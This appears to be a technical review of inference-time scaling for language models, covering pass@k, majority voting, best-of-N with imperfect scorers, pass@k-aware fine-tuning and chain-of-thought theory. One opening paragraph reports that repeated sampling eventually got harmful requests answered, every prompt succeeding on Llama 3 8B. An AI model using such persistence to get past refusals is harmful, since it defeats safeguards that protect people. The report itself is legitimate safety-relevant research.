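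Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved more generally that if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) for a large number of samples k. Halving the failures then takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is twice as many at b = 1 and sixteen times as many at b = 0.25. In both mathematics and attempts to get models to answer harmful requests, they found that the failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems and as a power law on average, as predicted. Llama 3 8B was an exception on the harmful requests. Every harmful prompt eventually worked on it, so there was no tail of very hard cases and the average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

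Substituting a model's observed success rate for p in the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, underestimates pass@k on average because the formula is concave in p. For example, if a model solves a problem in 1 of 10 attempts, this method gives a pass@5 of 0.41. The standard estimator instead computes the fraction of k-sample subsets that contain at least one correct answer. With n samples, c of them correct, this fraction is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example it is 0.5, since half of all groups of five attempts include the correct one.

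This estimator only works up to k = n. To predict pass@k for larger k, researchers have usually fitted a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, showed that such lines can predict pass rates above 100 per cent. One reason is that a slowly falling term that dominates at large k may be too small to detect at small k. They fitted a beta distribution of success rates directly to the counts of successes and spent more samples on the hardest problems. This gave the most accurate predictions across their models and datasets. Their reference data had 10,000 attempts per problem, too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero.

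### What repeated sampling has achieved

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of issues with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. But every model in the older Pythia family solved none of the CodeContests problems, which Brown and colleagues put down to less code in its training data.

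A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99 per cent. Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school-level word problems, and judged over 90 per cent of them sound. This check doesn't rule out lucky guesses by weaker models on harder problems. For example, Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, went from 0.27 to 57 per cent on the MATH benchmark with repeated sampling.

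The gains were much smaller where no program could check the answers. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 samples to 98.44 per cent at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports more recent results from three models that each answered the same 150 questions 16 times. The most common answer was correct in 78.4 per cent of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 87.7 per cent. Perfect selection would therefore have added 9.3 percentage points, but could not have helped in the remaining 12.3 per cent of cases, where every answer was wrong.

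### Majority voting and its ceiling

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. It needs no scorer, and the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct.

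Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, and we choose the most common answer among many samples. If no wrong answer has a probability above 0.1, this vote is almost always right. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.4, the vote is almost never right, although a single sample is right 30 per cent of the time. The number of samples needed depends on the gap in probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. If that wrong answer has a probability of 0.1, the correct answer's expected lead over it reaches two standard deviations after 36 samples. If it has a probability of 0.25, this takes nearly 900.

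Bay and Yearick measured how much Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct could gain on MATH-500 from choosing among many samples. A single sample was correct about 27 per cent of the time. Voting reached 45 per cent by about 64 samples and then barely changed, while at least one of 256 samples was correct on 88 per cent of the problems (pass@256). The model was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems. Thus, on more than half of the problems that voting got right, most samples were wrong but gave different wrong answers.

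Voting often selects a wrong answer on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that with small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than one sample on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens could identify those problems in advance.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, approached the ceiling with fewer samples. Their procedure samples answers until there is enough statistical evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one, so it uses little compute when the answers agree quickly. They also combined votes from different models, which can raise the ceiling when the models make different mistakes. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B reached 90.0 per cent in the limit of many votes and a weaker Nemotron model reached 73.0, while a weighted mixture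 of the two reached 93.3. The exam has 30 problems, so the mixture gained one problem over GPT-OSS-20B alone.

### Best-of-N and how far it moves the distribution

Best-of-N returns the answer that a scorer rates highest, so it can pick a correct answer that appeared only once and would lose a vote. With a perfect scorer, its accuracy equals pass@N.

The procedure defines a new distribution over answers, π_N. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the original distribution π₀ scores no higher than y. If each answer is individually very unlikely and no two answers have the same score, then

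π_N(y) ≈ N F(y)^(N−1) π₀(y)

because y must be one of the N samples and the other N − 1 must score lower. The KL divergence from π₀ is the average of log(π_N/π₀) under π_N, which is log N + (N − 1) E[log F]. Under π_N, F is distributed like the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that maximum is −1/N. Hence

KL(π_N‖π₀) ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

The distance from the original model is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 samples and 5.9 for N = 1,000 (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). It grows only logarithmically with N, so large shifts require very many samples.

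Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which is more plausible for long texts than for short final answers. They also proved that a best-of-N answer scores higher than a fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94 per cent at N = 16.

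Best-of-N can return an answer only if it sampled that answer, so it multiplies the answer's probability by at most N. If the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an answer, best-of-16 has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of returning it, even with a perfect scorer.

### Exact checkers and learned scorers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement it receives, although that statement may not capture the intended problem. Unit tests are weaker because they run a program on a limited set of inputs and may contain mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same solution. They also checked 122 CodeContests problems and found that 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

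For most other tasks, the scorer has to be a trained model. An outcome scorer reads a complete answer and gives it one number. It may be a reward model trained on labelled or ranked answers, or a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Outcome scorers take relatively little labelling to train when the final answers are known, because one label covers a whole solution. But a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets the same label as one reached through sound reasoning.

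A process reward model rates each step of the reasoning. It can show where a solution went wrong and judge unfinished work, which search procedures need. Training it requires a label for every step, either from people or from many sampled continuations of each partial solution. Comparing whole solutions also requires combining the step ratings into one score. If each step has a 0.98 chance of being right, the product is 0.82 for a ten-step solution and 0.45 for a forty-step one, so multiplying penalises long solutions. Using the lowest step rating avoids this penalty but makes the score depend on a single judgement.

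### Why accuracy stalls or falls with an imperfect scorer

Consider a pass/fail checker that accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. If a procedure samples until one answer passes, the odds that this answer is correct are

[p/(1 − p)] × (t/f)

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one passes the check, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more reliable. If the checker accepts every correct answer (t = 1) and 2 per cent of incorrect ones (f = 0.02), an accepted answer is correct 98 per cent of the time when the probability p that a sample is correct is 0.5, but only 34 per cent of the time when p is 0.01. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) identifies false positives from unit tests and model judges as a limit on repeated sampling.

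With numerical scores, accuracy can fall as more answers are sampled. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 1, and nearly all the wrong ones score 0, but one answer in a thousand is wrong and scores 2. Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, is correct when the sample includes at least one correct answer and no answer that scores 2. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.499^N. Accuracy rises from 50 per cent with one sample to 99 per cent with ten, then falls to 90 per cent with 100 and 37 per cent with 1,000. The scorer would still look excellent in a routine test, because its mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.004.

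This effect is known as reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on GSM8K first rose and then fell as N increased, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. In the paper's theory, best-of-N can make an inaccurately scored answer up to N times as likely as it was originally, so in the worst case the loss grows with the square root of the product of N and the scorer's mean squared error. But N also has to be at least about 1/p for a correct answer to be expected among the samples. The best N therefore differs from problem to problem, and p is usually unknown.

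Majority voting cannot fail in this way because it uses no scores. In the experiments of *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), it outperformed best-of-N and sequential revision for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### Better ways to use imperfect scorers

Huang and colleagues' remedy limits how far selection can raise the probability of any answer. It accepts or rejects samples under a penalty on the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when a few answers become much more probable. They proved that its performance doesn't degrade as N grows, and its accuracy on GSM8K didn't fall where best-of-N's did.

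*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with scoring. It groups the samples by final answer, discards answers whose share of the samples is below a threshold, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. In the example above, a threshold of 1 per cent would usually remove the flawed answers. With 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, best-of-N scored 83.6 per cent, majority voting 86.4 and Best-of-Majority between 86.0 and 87.4, depending on the threshold. The advantage over voting is at most one point, and a badly chosen threshold removes it. The benefit was clearer on the 2024 AIME, where best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of samples grew to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level. The filter can't help when the correct answer is itself rare, or when free-form answers can't be grouped.

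Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, improved the scorer instead. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 verifiers (reward models and judges) and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree, so it needs few labelled answers. If two verifiers make independent errors, how often they agree depends only on their accuracies and the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates that share from a small labelled sample, then finds the accuracies that best fit the agreement between all pairs of verifiers.

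The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Every method except the first chooses from 100 answers per question.

| Selection method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| One top-ranked reward model | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
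| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect selection (pass@100) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver closed 15.5 points of the 19.7-point gap between majority voting and perfect selection. The unweighted average did worse than majority voting, so the gain didn't come just from using more scorers. The result may overstate the gain, though, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe fitting separate models to groups of questions sorted by their observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers, which a deployed system wouldn't know. Running more than thirty verifiers on every answer also takes a lot of compute, so they trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98 per cent of Weaver's accuracy with 0.03 per cent of the verification compute.

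Adding verifiers can also make wrong answers more likely to be accepted if the verifiers share the same errors. Suppose each judge has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a certain wrong answer. A majority of three independent judges accepts it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of a large panel almost always does. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that adding model judges can have this effect when they share blind spots.

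### What training has to supply

Choosing among N generated answers only helps if the generator has some chance of producing a correct one, and in practice that chance can't be far below 1/N. The Pythia models failed all 10,000 attempts at each programming problem, so even a perfect checker would have had no correct answer to select.

The attempts also have to vary, but which kind of variety helps depends on the selection method. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) notes that with accurate selection, any increase in the correct answer's probability helps, whereas voting improves only if the correct answer becomes more likely than every wrong one. More varied sampling can therefore raise pass@k while making voting less accurate. Developers can train for pass@k directly, but the model still needs a selection method that can find the correct answer among varied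 attempts.

Finally, developers need a usable verifier, so they have to train one or write exact checks. The odds formula shows that when p is small, halving the false positive rate f improves the reliability of an accepted answer about as much as doubling p, although doubling p also halves the number of samples needed to find a correct answer. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, wrong answers from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often. If training doubles both p and f, accepted answers on hard problems are hardly more reliable than before, so developers need to remeasure the verifier's error rate each time the generator changes.

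## Training a model for the selection method it will be used with

Standard training scores a model's answers one at a time. Supervised fine-tuning makes each reference answer more probable, and reinforcement learning raises the average reward of a single sample. If a service then draws many answers and returns the best or the most common one, training has optimised the wrong quantity. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two problems. Model A always solves the first and never the second, while model B solves each 10 per cent of the time. With one attempt per problem, A scores 50 per cent and B scores 10. With fifty attempts and a perfect checker, A still scores 50 per cent, but B scores over 99.

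### An objective for a set of answers

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, replace the reward of one answer with the value of k answers together:

J(π) = E[f(x, y₁ … y_k)]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ … y_k are independent samples from the policy π, and f is the score that the inference procedure gets from the whole set. If r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each selection method has its own f:

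- **Pass@k:** f is the largest of r(y₁) … r(y_k).
- **Best-of-N:** f is r(y) for the answer y that the scorer rates highest.
- **Majority voting:** f is the reward of the most common final answer.

For one problem with success probability p, the chain rule gives the gradient of pass@k with respect to the weights:

∇[1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

Ordinary reward training follows ∇p. On a single problem, pass@k training follows the same direction but multiplies the step size by a factor that depends on p. At k = 8, this factor is about 5.6 for p = 0.05, 0.06 for p = 0.5 and less than 0.000001 for p = 0.9. It falls below 1 when p rises above about 0.26. Over a whole training set, pass@8 training therefore puts more weight than ordinary training on problems the model solves less than about a quarter of the time, and almost no weight on those it nearly always solves.

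The factor can't exceed k, so it does little for problems the model almost never solves. Training has to estimate ∇p from correct samples, and if p is one in ten thousand, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight samples contain a correct answer.

Training for majority voting gives the most weight to problems where the vote is close, and little to the hard problems that pass@k training emphasises. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers and the majority is taken over seven independent samples, each correct with probability p. The correct answer wins with four or more votes, and the derivative of its chance of winning with respect to p is 140p³(1 − p)³. That is 2.2 at p = 0.5, 0.10 at p = 0.9 and only 0.015 at p = 0.05.

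### Overconfidence from supervised fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, training it on final answers without reasoning. Between the first and fourth epochs, pass@1 on test problems rose from 4.4 to 7.4 per cent, but pass@256 fell from 65.2 to 44.5 per cent and the score with about 4,000 samples fell from 82.5 to 63.0 per cent.

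The model had become overconfident. The probability of its greedy answer kept rising, even on test problems where that answer was wrong. Once a wrong answer has most of the probability, further samples mostly repeat it. Easy training problems were part of the cause. Late in the first pass, another training step on the easiest problems increased the test loss for pass@256.

Their remedy, Direct Coverage Optimization, minimises −log(1 − (1 − p)^N), where p is the probability of the reference answer. Compared with the usual loss, −log p, this multiplies each example's gradient by

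F = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With N = 256, F is 0.88 at p = 0.001 and about 0.00003 at p = 0.05, so training stops increasing an answer's probability once it is well above 1/N. F approaches 1 on the hardest problems. Even a problem the model never solves gives a full training signal, because the data include the correct answer, whereas reinforcement learning would have to find it by sampling.

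The damage was much smaller when the training data included worked solutions, which is more common. After five epochs, ordinary fine-tuning reached 9.9 per cent at pass@1 and 60.9 per cent at pass@64, while an approximate version of the new loss reached 7.8 and 64.3 per cent. No single training value of N was best for every number of samples at inference.

Chen and colleagues applied that last fact to formal theorem proving. They trained five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one with the ordinary loss and four that spread their probability over more candidate proof steps. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, the best single version proved 39.5 per cent of the theorems with about 4,000 attempts, compared with 37.4 per cent for the ordinary version. All five versions together proved 43.6 per cent, while the ordinary version proved 39.5 per cent with the same total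 number of attempts.

### Reinforcement learning for best-of-N and for voting

An early attempt to train directly for best-of-N had to deal with the selection step. A small change in the weights either leaves the top-rated answer as it was or switches to a different one, so the choice has no useful derivative. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, worked instead with the distribution of the answers that best-of-N returns, which they approximated as

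π_N(y) ∝ π(y) exp(λ_N Q(y))

Q(y) is the probability that y scores at least as high as a fresh sample, and λ_N is a constant that grows with N. This expression is differentiable with respect to the model's probabilities. For right-or-wrong rewards and a perfect verifier, no approximation is needed. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by (1 − p)^(N−1) and that of each correct answer by [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p. At p = 0.1 and N = 8, wrong answers become about half as likely and correct ones 5.7 times as likely.

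With 32 samples and a learned verifier, this training raised Gemma 2B's MATH score from 26.8 to 30.8 per cent. Accuracy with a single sample also rose, from 22 to 26 per cent. A variant trained with the true reward raised pass@32 from 60.0 to 67.0 per cent. On HumanEval, training for many attempts raised pass@16 from 61.6 to 67.1 per cent, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8 per cent.

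The scorer used in training mattered as much as the number of samples. The model trained with the learned verifier barely improved at pass@32, and models trained with the true reward gained much less when the learned verifier was used to select among samples.

Tang and colleagues' method works for any f. It credits each sample with its marginal contribution,

A_i = f(all k answers) − f(all answers except y_i)

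and then changes the log-probability of y_i in proportion to A_i. The subtracted term doesn't depend on y_i, so it reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. For pass@k, a sample earns credit only if it is the sole correct answer in its group. The other k − 1 samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and any of the k samples can be the lucky one, which gives back the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1). In a vote, nobody gets credit if the leading answer is more than one vote ahead.

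Many groups therefore provide no training signal. Even at p = 1/8, the best case for k = 8, only 39 per cent of groups contain exactly one correct answer. Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average credit from every A_i, so that the incorrect samples in a group with one correct answer receive a signal too. This introduces a mild bias, because in expectation the variant trains the model for k − 1 samples instead of k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose credits have an expected value of zero, which is meant to make training more stable.

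The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct solved after training on CodeContests with k = 8. TACO is another set of programming problems, which the model did not train on. PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@10 | CodeContests pass@100 | TACO hard pass@1 | TACO hard pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
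| Policy gradient, average reward | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| PPO, average reward | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| PPO, pass@8 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 | 7.6 | 18.7 |
| PPO, pass@8 with average credit subtracted | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 | 7.7 | 21.3 |

Training a model for eight attempts still helped when it was given a hundred. This training lowered pass@1 by two to six points on CodeContests and by almost nothing on the hard TACO problems.

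The advantage mostly disappeared on MATH. Ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did just as well at pass@4 on test problems and fell behind only with more samples. The 70-billion-parameter model already solved about 90 per cent of the training problems within four attempts, which left few groups to learn from.

Training for majority voting brought slight gains at best. On MATH test problems, the exact estimator did slightly worse than ordinary training, and the biased estimator did slightly better. Ordinary training probably already provides most of the benefit, because raising the chance that a single answer is correct usually also makes the correct answer more likely to win a vote.

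### Getting the same effect from one answer per prompt

Since pass@k only rescales the gradient on each problem, training shouldn't need k fresh answers at every step. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, turned this into an exact result for training with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy is again the starting distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with each problem's reward scaled by k(1 − p\*)^(k−1). Here p\* is the success probability after training. If p₀ is the probability before training, p\* is the solution of

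k(1 − p\*)^(k−1) = β log[p\*(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p\*))]

Solving this for β = 0.2 and k = 8 gives the following optima:

| Success rate before training | After ordinary training | After pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 21% |
| 1% | 60% | 29% |
| 50% | 99% | 54% |

Pass@8 training barely changes the success rate on the easy problem and mostly improves the hardest one. It also stops improving the middle problem early, since a 29 per cent success rate per attempt already gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Averaged over the three problems, pass@8 is 93 per cent instead of 70, but pass@1 is 35 per cent instead of 54. A real run would reach these values only if it sampled enough of the rare correct answers.

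The practical method, KAPPO, samples the starting model once to estimate p₀ for every problem, computes the scaling factor and then runs an existing training algorithm with adjusted rewards or penalties. One version needs only one new answer per prompt and matched a dedicated pass@k algorithm that draws two or four answers. The initial sampling added at most 5 per cent to training time. On the 2026 AIME, models trained with k above 1 usually gained less at pass@1 than those trained with k = 1 but overtook them as the number of samples grew.

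### How pass@k training can lower pass@1

In the table above, pass@8 training gives a lower pass@1 than ordinary training would, but no problem ends below its starting point. Matrenok and colleagues' equation guarantees this, because its left side is positive, so p\* must exceed p₀. In practice, though, pass@1 can fall below its starting value. The equation treats every problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so a step that improves performance on one prompt can reduce it on another, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains.

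Let J₁ be average pass@1 and J_k average pass@k. For each prompt x, let w(x) be the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1), and let a(x) be the inner product of that prompt's ∇p with ∇J₁. A negative a(x) means that improving on x tends to lower average pass@1. Then

∇J_k · ∇J₁ = E[w(x)a(x)] = E[w(x)] ‖∇J₁‖² + Cov(w(x), a(x))

If this is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. The first term on the right is never negative, so the two gradients conflict only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. For that to happen, some prompts must have a negative a(x), and they must tend to be the hard ones, which get the largest weights. If the harmful prompts are all harder than the rest by a clear margin, the gradients always conflict above some value of k. If no two prompts interfere with each other, the gradients don't conflict at any k.

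In a toy example, a model barely distinguishes two prompts that need opposite answers. It solves one 86 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Pass@10 training gives them weights of about 0.0000002 and 3.9, so the update depends almost entirely on the harder prompt. One large step raises average pass@10 from 83 to 95 per cent but lowers average pass@1 from 48 to 46 per cent.

Barakat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two distilled reasoning models. For one model, they used 86 MATH problems that it rarely solved and 464 that it nearly always solved. The average of a(x) was positive with equal weights and negative with pass@k weights. Leaving out problems of medium difficulty and measuring gradients only at the last hidden layer makes a conflict easier to find.

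A full training run is better evidence. The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 and tested it on all 500 problems of MATH-500. Over 500 steps, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent and pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7, averaged over five runs. The cosine between the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients fell from 0.03 to −0.25 and was already negative at the first checkpoint. The result covers only one small model and one benchmark. The theory also describes single steps, so pass@1 could recover later in training as the success rates change.

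Pass@1 and pass@k can also rise together. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base raised pass@1 from 19.2 to 42.6 per cent across five benchmarks and pass@32 from 62.7 to 69.4 per cent. That base model had far more room to improve than one that starts at 70 per cent.

### One adapter for each answer

If shared weights cause the conflict, one option is to share fewer of them. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) train k policies together and draw exactly one answer from each. Each policy is a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the same frozen language model. Sampling repeatedly from a single policy wastes attempts on duplicates. If a model has five equally likely approaches to a problem, five samples cover all of them less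 than 4 per cent of the time.

They compared five such adapters with a single policy trained for the same number of attempts. The arithmetic task used a tiny transformer with five separate networks instead of adapters.

| Task | Pass@5, single policy | Pass@5, five policies | Pass@1, single policy | Pass@1, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 95.5 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 32.5 |
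| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 90.6 | 93.2 | 56.8 | 39.8 |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 74.2 | 80.3 | 40.9 | 34.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic (word problems) | 85.5 | 90.4 | 52.1 | 56.6 |

On Sudoku, a single adapter five times as large scored only 74.2 per cent, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. Five independently trained adapters also did worse than the jointly trained ones, which suggests that training the policies together mattered.

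Pass@1 fell on three of the four tasks because the policies had specialised. If each of five policies solved a different fifth of the problems, one answer from each would solve every problem, but one answer from a random policy would be right 20 per cent of the time. Five random picks would solve 67 per cent, because they would often miss the policy that was needed. In the experiments, picking policies at random did worse than the single policy on three of the four tasks. Pass@1 did not fall on GSM-Symbolic, but the single policy's training collapsed on that task in two of three runs, so the policy's scores there come from checkpoints saved before the collapse.

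Mahajan and colleagues consider the lower pass@1 an expected result of training for pass@5. Their method therefore suits tasks with a reliable checker. A service that sometimes has to answer in one attempt would need a separate adapter trained for single attempts.

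## Training models to reason at length before answering

Separate samples from a model are independent, so one attempt can't use the results of another. A chain of thought puts extra computation into a single attempt, where each step can build on earlier ones. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on the models' own long attempts, which has made written reasoning far more useful than prompting alone did.

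### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer with 80 layers performs 80 sequential rounds of computation for each token. A longer input adds parallel work to each round but doesn't add rounds. Some problems appear to need more rounds as they grow. Suppose a prompt lists a thousand swaps among five cups and asks for the final order. Applying the swaps in turn takes a thousand steps. Combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds, but that number still rises with the length of the list.

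If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each pass has only one swap to apply, because the previous order is part of its input. An 80-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 80,000 rounds of computation in a row.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that attention layers work like stages of parallel computation, so researchers compare transformers with logic circuits of limited depth. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The cup problem lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a larger class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt.

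Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate tokens add. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of intermediate tokens, and let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, solves in about t steps, and SPACE(s) those it solves with about s cells of memory. A second upper bound limits CoT(t(n)) to problems solvable in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The power of the transformer therefore depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input:

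| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, the class that needs logarithmic memory; possibly nothing new |
| Proportional to n | All problems of tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups; nothing that needs more than linear memory |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

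The lower bound comes from a construction in which each written token records the new state, written symbol and direction of movement for one step of a Turing machine. To read the tape, the next pass adds up the moves so far to find the current position, then looks for the latest token that wrote there. Because attention computes averages, the same position x appears as different values, x/i at the i-th token and x/j at the j-th. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by normalising the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length one. The result depends only on x, and two such vectors have an inner product of 1 only when their positions match, so attention can find the right token. For chains of polynomial length, the upper bound is P, because running a transformer a polynomial number of times takes polynomial time.

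These results assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. The construction also needs three idealisations. Attention must spread evenly over some positions and ignore the rest, each position must attend only to earlier ones, not itself, and each layer must be able to normalise a chosen part of its input. The upper bounds hold without these three. Most importantly, the theorem states that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them. Models can also add serial steps without generating text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped layers can reproduce deterministic chains of thought in the same number of iterations.

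### How reinforcement learning makes responses longer

OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread these charts because their compute axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

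DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a full training procedure four months after o1's release. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company turned a base model into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by RLVR. The algorithm was GRPO, and it ran as follows:

1. Take 32 questions whose answers a program can check, and sample 16 responses to each from the current model at temperature 1.
2. Give each response a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. Ignore the content of the reasoning.
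3. Compare each reward with the others for the same question, by computing A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens of responses with a positive A_i become more probable and those of responses with a negative A_i less probable. Limit how far one update can change a token's probability, and add a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.
5. Repeat for 10,400 steps, generating fresh responses after every 16 updates.

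If four of the 16 responses are correct and all follow the format, each correct one gets an advantage A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek trained on about 5.3 million responses over the run.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, A. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training therefore reinforces every step of the response, including the correction. During training, the model began to check its work and try other approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. Its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward included nothing for length. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent with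 majority voting.

Length and accuracy rose together, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from length, because the individual reasoning steps may have improved as well. Better evidence comes from late in the run, at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on each response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped. The old limit had evidently been reducing accuracy, though some of the jump may have come from responses that could now finish.

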